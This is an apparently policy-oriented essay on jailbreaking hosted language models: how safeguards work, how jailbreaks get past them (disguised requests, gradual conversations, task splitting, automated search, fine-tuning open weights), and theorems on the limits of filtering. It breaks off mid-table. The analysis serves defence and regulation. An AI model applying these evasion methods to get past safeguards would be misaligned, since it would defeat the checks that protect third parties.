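# Hardening usage restrictions on language models against jailbreaks: what law and technical safeguards can achieve

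## What usage restrictions and jailbreaks are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many things that their developers do not want the public to use them for. A usage restriction is a rule on what people may use a model for. Some restrictions exist only in a written policy, while developers back others with safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that enforce the rule. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that government testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tried. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. Lawmakers who want restrictions to hold therefore have to decide exactly what to require.

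### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers and that customers use over the internet, to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the largest developers forbid this in writing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists ransomware as a prohibited use, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, prohibit malicious cyber activity in general. Both companies also prohibit getting around their safeguards, so a user who jailbreaks the model without permission breaks the rules whatever the answer contains.

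A written policy does not stop a request from going through. It gives the company grounds for closing an account and gives its engineers a specification. That specification can itself be flawed, because much of what it covers helps defenders as well as criminals. Ransomware is a comparatively easy case. Probing a computer system for weaknesses is harder, because Anthropic allows it if the owner has agreed, and a model cannot verify that agreement from a few paragraphs of text. Trusted access programmes address this problem by giving verified users capabilities that the developer blocks for the public. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

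What happens next varies by company, but Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical assistant with the safeguards they expect leading developers to use. In their example, a safety classifier checks the request before the model receives it. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests, answers or a model's internal activity and blocks what looks prohibited. It should block and log a plainly worded request for ransomware, but it may miss one whose wording looks harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, writing on behalf of its member companies, concedes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that one common type of classifier misses requests that a user splits into innocent-looking steps or spreads over several accounts. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, which are called false positives.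 Developers can reduce misses by accepting more false positives, and Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to catch some requests that it knows are probably innocent.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline prohibited requests, partly by showing it examples of good refusals and partly by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's policy and training staff work out together which behaviours to build in. Refusal training changes how the model tends to respond but does not remove its knowledge. A model that declines a direct request for ransomware may comply when the request is reworded or placed in another setting, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Training harder against this can produce a model that declines ordinary medical questions.

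If the model does begin to write the ransomware, another classifier checks the answer and can cut it off. This fails when a harmful answer looks harmless, or when nobody has built a classifier for the subject. Anthropic's policy forbids fake reviews, plagiarism and spam as well as weapons, but the company mentions real-time safeguards only in "select domains". The difference shows up in tests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. A developer's claim that its restrictions are robust may therefore be true of only some of them.

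The last stage deals with the user rather than the text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag an account and trained staff read the conversation in context. The company may then ban the user, look for that user's other accounts and, where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every sort of breach, including use from unsupported countries, so we can infer little about jailbreaks from it. In the same months, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans. A ban comes too late if the user needed only one answer, and it achieves little if the user can quickly open a new account.

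Developers call this approach defence in depth: it combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat more than one. Three safeguards that each miss one prohibited request in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a disguise that fools the model has a fair chance of fooling a classifier that is itself a language model. Attackers can also try again. Even at one in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts give roughly a 63% chance of at least one success. Account enforcement is therefore more important than its position as the last safeguard suggests, because it slows attackers down. Clymer and colleagues account for this by adding the time a user would lose to each ban to the time that user spends looking for a jailbreak.

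### What counts as a jailbreak

A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few prohibited behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of them, and it worries developers far more because anyone planning serious harm is likely to need many answers. Sources differ on how wide that range must be. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions within one field. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring a mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the response matches what a model without restrictions would give. A technique can pass one of these tests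 and fail another. In Anthropic's trials, successful jailbreaks usually produced less detail than an unguarded model does, though the company thinks this is largely because testers moved on once they had a passing score.

People also disagree about how minor a bypass can be and still count as a jailbreak. After the release of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with heavy cybersecurity safeguards, a well-known hacker posted screenshots of answers on explosives and other sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic later published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that used a broader definition, covering any unusual way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and the bottom of the scale included cases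 of no real severity. Both usages are defensible. A statute that forbade "jailbreaks" would have to choose between them, and under the broad one a developer would almost always be in breach.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as a web page, and so diverts the model from the user's request.

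Methods of getting past safeguards fall into a few broad types. Disguised requests hide a prohibited purpose behind different wording or a different setting. Gradual conversations start harmlessly and move towards the prohibited subject over many turns, so that no single message stands out. A user can also split a task into parts that each look innocent and combine the results elsewhere. This is hard to counter because the same requests are often innocent when other people make them. In automated search, a program tries variations of a request and keeps whatever brings it closer to an answer.

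Modifying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, differs from jailbreaking through prompts because it changes the model itself. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer's classifiers and account bans don't cover downloaded copies, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Davies reports that open-weight models are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some developers also let customers train hosted models on data the customers supply, which can expose those models to the same kind of attack.

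Since 2022, attackers and developers have repeatedly adapted to each other's methods. That November OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and users were soon sharing "Do Anything Now", a text they could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. In 2023 a paper titled *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that software could search for such texts automatically. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, was still wondering in June 2026 whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack. Developers responded mainly with classifiers. Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the UK AI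 Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. In January 2026 Anthropic's successor system withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat safeguards to find weaknesses) without a universal jailbreak. A month later the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CNAS, the institute needed only six hours in April to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in June the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

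### Three attackers

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field where the harm would occur and less than $30,000 to spend. A model could give novices the most uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get from other available tools. Novices are also unlikely to invent a jailbreak and will look for one that somebody else has published or is selling, so the hypothetical developer in their paper buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay.

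A skilled individual can find new jailbreaks alone, given time. Anthropic measured how long this takes in a public challenge that tested an early version of its classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic warns against applying these numbers to its products, which use smaller classifiers and aim for fewer false positives, and may therefore be easier to break. A person may also be good at jailbreaking without knowing how to use a correct answer about chemistry to cause harm, or have that knowledge without being able to jailbreak a model.

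The well-funded team has both kinds of skill, along with computing power for automated search and the means to replace accounts as fast as it loses them. It is the clearest case of an adaptive attacker, one who changes method in response to the defence. The UK institute's testers give some idea of what such a team can do in hours or days. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models. The test found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 on the two best-protected models, and the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four. A state or a criminal enterprise can easily afford $14,000. That sum is even within the novice's budget, so these models are protected from novices mostly because novices do not know how to spend the money.

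### Three kinds of duty

A law can require robust restrictions in different ways. An outcome duty obliges the developer to achieve a result, such as that no bypass works. The nearest example so far is the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, which was not carefully drafted. The US government barred all foreign nationals from the model on the basis of a single reported bypass.

A reasonable-care duty requires the developer to take the precautions a careful developer would take. As in ordinary negligence law, a court looks at what the defendant did beforehand, and the fact that somebody got past the safeguards does not settle the case by itself. Anthropic faced the same choice of standard in 2025, when it had to say what "robust" meant in its own commitment to be robust against persistent attempts at misuse. It settled on putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm,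 and expressly rejected a reading that required safeguards to be 100% effective. A company interpreting its own promise has an obvious interest in the lenient reading, but nobody has shown how to meet the strict one.

A process duty requires the developer to assess, document, test, report or disclose, whatever the result. For example, under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic publishes reports on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai. A developer can comply with such a duty even when its safeguards fail, so the duty is easy to meet, but it is unclear how much it improves safety.

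Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, told an interviewer that no security system is perfect and that the useful question is how much effort a jailbreak takes, according to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM. If he is right, no developer can meet an outcome duty that forbids every bypass, but some hosted models might meet one that forbids, for example, any publicly known universal jailbreak that a novice could use. Which of the three duties can a developer meet, and in what wording, when some bypass is always likely?

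## Mathematical limits on filtering a language model

Testers have broken every system they tried, but that doesn't prove that every filter can be broken. Three groups of researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. Popular accounts tend to overstate their results. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". The theorems are narrower, and what a legislator may conclude from them depends on their assumptions.

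### Bringing out rare behaviour

Refusal training makes bad answers rare, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that rarity alone gives little protection. They treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The badly behaved generator's initial weight in the mixture is α, which good training makes tiny.

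The theorem needs α to be above zero, and it needs the bad generator's average score to stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also needs the two generators to remain distinguishable: each further sentence from the bad one must add, on average, more than a fixed amount β of evidence about which of them wrote the text. Under those assumptions, for any ε above zero, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The guaranteed length of that prompt, in sentences, is

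$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

The proof applies Bayes' rule. A model continues the text it is given, so weight shifts towards the bad generator when that text contains sentences that the bad generator would probably have written and the good one probably wouldn't. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad generator by about $e^{\beta}$, which soon makes up for even a minute α. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With the values least favourable to the attacker, 30 and 5, the starting weight is about one in ten trillion, and the formula gives seven sentences for ε = 0.1. Training that made the behaviour a million times rarer still would add only three sentences.

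Some defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt. If the developer places fixed instructions before every conversation, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than a sentence to the prompt the attacker needs at β = 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good generator, so the user must write more text to outweigh them.

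If training removed a behaviour entirely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply, though complete removal would be hard to verify. Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length might help, and their framework does not cover methods that steer a model's internal activity while it runs. The gap is larger for hosted models, because the theorem covers the model alone, without a classifier around it. The prompt in the proof consists of text that the bad generator would typically write, which a safety classifier ought to catch. The score also measures how bad a sentence is, not whether its advice works, so a model can score as badly behaved without being competent at chemistry.

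*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines the related question of how far any training algorithm can improve a given base model, by a given measure of good answers. The answer could help developers estimate how much further refusal training can improve a model, but it would not show what a hostile prompt can undo.

### Codes a filter cannot read

A developer who doesn't trust the model to refuse can put a filter around it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why a filter that judges meaning cannot be perfect.

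One limit comes from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Malicious behaviour is a property that only some programs have, so no filter can correctly sort every program that a model might receive or write. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

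Their own theorem avoids that objection because it covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any code (a reversible way of rewriting text) the user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the answer and has no access to the code must either allow everything or block everything.

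A filter that must block every encoded version of a forbidden text would have to block all text. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, and a user who holds that code could read the harmless-looking answer as the harmful one. The filter cannot rule this out, so it has to block the permitted text.

The existence of some code that could evade a filter is weaker evidence of a practical attack than it may seem. A code built so that "Good morning" decodes to a particular recipe already contains the recipe, so a user who could write that code would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would rely on a general code chosen without knowing the answer. General codes usually produce odd-looking text, which a filter can block, though this inconveniences some legitimate users. The user also has to explain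 the code to the model, so a filter that reads the request together with the answer has more information for detecting the attack. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover such a filter, and they did not consider classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They also did not claim that a guarantee is always impossible. A model that could choose only from a list of pre-approved answers would be safe, but not very useful.

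Glukhov and colleagues also analyse how a user can defeat any filter that judges each exchange separately, by splitting a forbidden task into innocent parts. But the user must know how the parts fit together, and someone who already knows that may gain little from the model's help. In the extreme case, a model will supply the letters of the alphabet, from which a user who knows the right order can assemble any forbidden text. They conclude that filtering belongs to computer security, where engineers routinely use access controls and user monitoring to manage problems they cannot solve.

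### Puzzles a filter cannot solve in time

A filter that blocks suspicious-looking prompts can still miss harmful ones. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to construct harmful prompts that look entirely ordinary.

The argument uses the time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. The sender multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n. Solving the puzzle means squaring a number r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 16. They raise 2 to the power $2^{10}$ = 1,024, so someone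 who knows the primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7−1)(11−1) = 60, which is 4, and compute $2^4$ = 16 directly.

The main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and an attacker whose prompts make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones.

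In outline, the proof relies on the random choices that a text generator makes between likely next words. The attacker locks the harmful request inside a puzzle and uses the locked message in place of those random choices, so the generator produces text that reads like an innocent prompt. The model in the proof works back from the prompt to the choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the locked message from true randomness, so it must either pass the prompt or block innocent prompts as well.

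Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They assume that determining whether an answer is harmful takes longer than the filter can run. This assumption represents harm that only becomes clear in the world, such as that of a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They say output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore has little bearing on an answer that any expert would identify as instructions for a weapon.

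The theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by co-author Greg Gluch. The proof wraps an ordinary model in a new one designed to look for hidden puzzles. The attacker and the model need no shared secret, but the model must look for these puzzles. Two variants in the 2025 paper defeat stronger filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or published key.

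Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had dismissed as theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, add that an outside body may have to impose a filter without seeing the model's internals, in which case the filter must work for every possible model. This is a fair argument about a regulator's universal filter, but it is weaker for a company that filters its own model and can inspect it.

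The theorem covers filters whose running time is below $t^{\varepsilon}$, where t is the model's running time and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model could run for a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million. Ball and colleagues observe that commercial filters are much smaller than the models they guard, and cite one with about 12 billion parameters. But a filter that uses a fiftieth of its model's compute is smaller only by a constant factor, and the theorem as proved does not cover it.

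### The refuted hypothesis

Ball and colleagues rely on unproved hardness assumptions, and in October 2026 a famous assumption of this kind turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time to solve (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any c above zero. OpenAI also announced a refutation, and a simpler one followed within about a month (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

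The filtering theorem would still hold if the exponential time hypothesis were false, because its proof doesn't depend on it. The 2025 paper assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes. The 2026 version makes the more general assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, and also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would break neither paper's assumptions, since subexponential time can still be far longer than any polynomial. Factoring has had a subexponential algorithm for decades, and cryptographers responded by choosing larger numbers. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break the 2026 assumptions, because one-way functions could not then exist.

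The practical effect is even smaller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. Quantum computers threaten the repeated-squaring puzzle more directly, but cryptographers have already built time-lock puzzles on a problem that may resist quantum attacks. Even if an assumption were broken, that would only remove the proof, without providing a working filter.

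### Boundaries learned from examples

A simpler argument supports nearly the same practical conclusion without cryptography. Developers train a safety classifier on a finite set of examples labelled harmful or harmless. Many different boundaries fit those examples equally well, and training produces one of them. The classifier mislabels inputs wherever that boundary differs from the correct one, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

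High accuracy does not show that a filter will stop attackers, because accuracy is an average over ordinary requests and attackers don't send ordinary requests. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on a million randomly chosen requests, the test would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate on similar requests was below about three in a million. That would still allow up to about 3,000 errors in a billion requests, and the bound does not apply to requests designed to fool the classifier.

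The claim that a classifier "always misplaces some cases" is strictly too strong, because training could find exactly the right boundary by luck, though no finite test would confirm it. A classifier can also avoid mistakes if it may answer "don't know". Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues that looks for two rules that both fit all the training examples but disagree about the new input, and abstains if it finds such a pair. It rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and the answers it does give are very probably right. This requires the true rule to belong to a known family of limited complexity, which is a strong assumption for "harmful", because people disagree about whether an answer is harmful and context can change the verdict.

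*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) makes the trade-off with usefulness more exact. It proves that a wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, cannot eliminate all failures if it leaves safe prompts usable and treats similar prompts similarly. If a wrapper never changes safe prompts and never treats nearly identical prompts very differently, it must also leave prompts right at the edge of safety unchanged. A classifier that blocks prompts outright does not meet the second condition, because it switches abruptly from answering to refusing, and it wrongly blocks some safe prompts near the edge.

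*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that randomly alters a prompt to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording, then repairs the text to keep the model helpful. The paper's theoretical analysis applies to any defence of this general type, and it reports success against adaptive attackers. Guarantees of this sort bound the chance of failure only under stated assumptions about the attack and the model. They don't cover attackers who violate those assumptions, so they are compatible with a theorem that rules out protection against every attacker.

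### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can defeat even a very good filter. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. At p = 0.001, this chance rises from 63% after 1,000 attempts to 95% after about 3,000. Reducing p to 0.0001 lowers the chance over 1,000 attempts to under 10%. Limiting the number of attempts can lower it further. If the developer bans a user after 20 attempts, that user has a 2% chance of success even at p = 0.001.

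Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose that one technique in a hundred works 10% of the time and the rest never work. A randomly chosen technique then succeeds on a given attempt with probability 0.001, as before. An attacker who picks one technique and repeats it 1,000 times has only about a 1% chance of success, because the technique probably never works. An attacker who picks at random again before each attempt still has a 63% chance. After the first success, the attacker has a technique that works one time in ten and can share it with people who could never have found it themselves. Attackers also learn from near misses, which raises p, while developers repair weaknesses, which lowers it. The formula is best used to show why a low failure rate per request does not guarantee safety, and it is nearly useless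 for predicting how a particular attacker will fare.

### From theorem to legal duty

These results give a developer good reason not to promise that no bypass will ever work, but they are no reason for legislators to think that safeguards are useless. A guarantee must hold against the most capable attacker imaginable, whereas the value of a safeguard depends on how many actual people it stops and what they would have done. None of the three theorems measures how much money or how many working hours a bypass requires, so testers have to measure these separately. Wolf and colleagues come closest with their count of sentences, but a short prompt may take a long time to find. The theorems also don't measure how much harm a successful bypass makes possible.

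Suppose 1,000 people seek help with a weapon and a safeguard stops 950 of them. The safeguard is not a guarantee, but it turns most people away. It is less certain how much harm this prevents, because the 50 who get through are likely to be the most skilled and may be the most dangerous.

Ball and colleagues draw policy conclusions that go further than the proofs. In the 2026 version they write that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Their theorem on prompts shows that a much weaker filter can fail, but not that an equally powerful one would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald say that such a filter might also be fooled, and the theorem on answers already applies to filters stronger than the model. Ball and colleagues' recommendation that government auditors should have access to a model's weights has better support, since all these proofs concern filters that work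 from outside the model. The theorem doesn't apply to an auditor with that access, but this doesn't ensure that the auditor will find anything.

The theorems also give a developer little excuse after a jailbreak. If a simple rewording got past the safeguards, a proof about time-lock puzzles has no bearing on whether the developer could have prevented it.

Software law has long dealt with similar limits. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary programs, and in the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every computer virus without error. People still buy antivirus software, and legislators still require security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers to provide security appropriate to the risks, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to fix those that emerge later. A manufacturer can comply even if undiscovered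 flaws remain, because the duty depends on what is known and what is proportionate.

The comparison with software security has limits. Software security mostly protects customers from outsiders, whereas the person attacking a model's safeguards is the customer. A software patch also often fixes a particular flaw permanently, while a retrained classifier may block one version of a jailbreak and miss similar ones. A duty to fix known jailbreaks would therefore need to specify how broad a range of prompts similar to the reported one the fix must block.

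## Refusal training and filters on hosted models

The impossibility theorems do not establish how much work it takes to get past a real safeguard. Developers have tried to measure this by building filters and paying people to break them. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results, so much of the evidence comes from a company testing its own product.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of documents. This gives it broad abilities but doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers add refusals in later training. They collect example conversations, including some in which the assistant declines a prohibited request, and adjust the model's weights until it tends to answer similarly. Then the model produces several answers to the same question, people mark the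 ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely. Human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers, so developers also have another model judge answers against written principles. In adversarial training, they search for prompts that still get past the refusals and add examples of the right response to the training data.

The model learns when to refuse from examples, and a disguised request may look more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and kept those that worked on a model without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refusal training, declined only 14% of them.

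Refusal training looked even weaker in another of their comparisons. On a sample of prompts from human red-teamers, a model without refusal training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time, and a model with it 14%. But the red-teamers had written those prompts for a model that already had refusal training, so the sample contained few of the plain requests that such training stops. Many prompts were also so heavily reworded that even the model without refusal training didn't give a useful answer.

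Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in the company's fixed tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models naturally do worse. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who adapted over several turns, in a test that a model passes only if it resists every attempt. Without filters, however, it still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the cybersecurity jailbreaks.

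### Filters trained from written rules

In January 2025, Anthropic responded to jailbreaks by putting two classifiers around the model. Developers write a list of rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describing both forbidden and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to block all chemistry.

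A model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Sharma and colleagues added harmless material from contractors and trained the classifiers on all of this data. When a new threat appears, or the filter blocks too much, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

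The input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. It is also trained to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, which partly remedies the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues proved for filters that check only answers.

The output filter works while the model is writing. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. In training, each answer has a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The training procedure minimises

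$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum penalises the gap between the filter's estimate from the first T′ tokens and the label of the whole answer, for every T′ up to the answer's length T. The other term keeps the filter good at predicting text, and λ sets that term's weight. A filter trained this way can stop a harmful answer before the user has seen much of it, without delaying harmless answers.

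### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader accepted an answer if it earned at least half as many points for relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a technique that got answers to all ten questions. One had appeared to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

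The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set only a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a technique that answers some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports did get acceptable answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that if an attacker needed detailed answers for ten steps and had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power). They offer this model only as an illustration, and it fits novices best. A trained chemist who is stuck on two steps needs only two answers, so Willison's objection is stronger for skilled attackers.

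To make a usable version, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers, described permitted content in more detail and reset the thresholds. This version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. These figures apply only to rules about chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. People asking about chemistry also met more refusals than average.

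Anthropic's week-long public challenge on chemical weapons followed in February 2025. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the guarded model. Four participants answered every question, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, participants who could learn from their failures got past the filter within a week, even though it stopped more than 95% of a fixed set of attacks.

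### Reading the question with the answer

The first version's input filter checked only the question, and its output filter checked only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this by hiding a request in harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The disguise also makes the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49% and 32%. Because the size of the loss varies, attackers may find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

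The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. It needed about 50% more compute than the two older filters. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can be set to flag exchanges readily.

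They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which reads the model's internal activity. While processing each token, a model computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token t, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

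Probes are difficult to train because a harmful answer can open with the same sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards one half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and τ is a constant. Positions with low scores then count very little, so the probe can score the text as harmless until the answer turns harmful.

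In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak it over 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and was defined as an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack got all eight questions answered at that level. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each design.

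| Design | High-risk finds | Running cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
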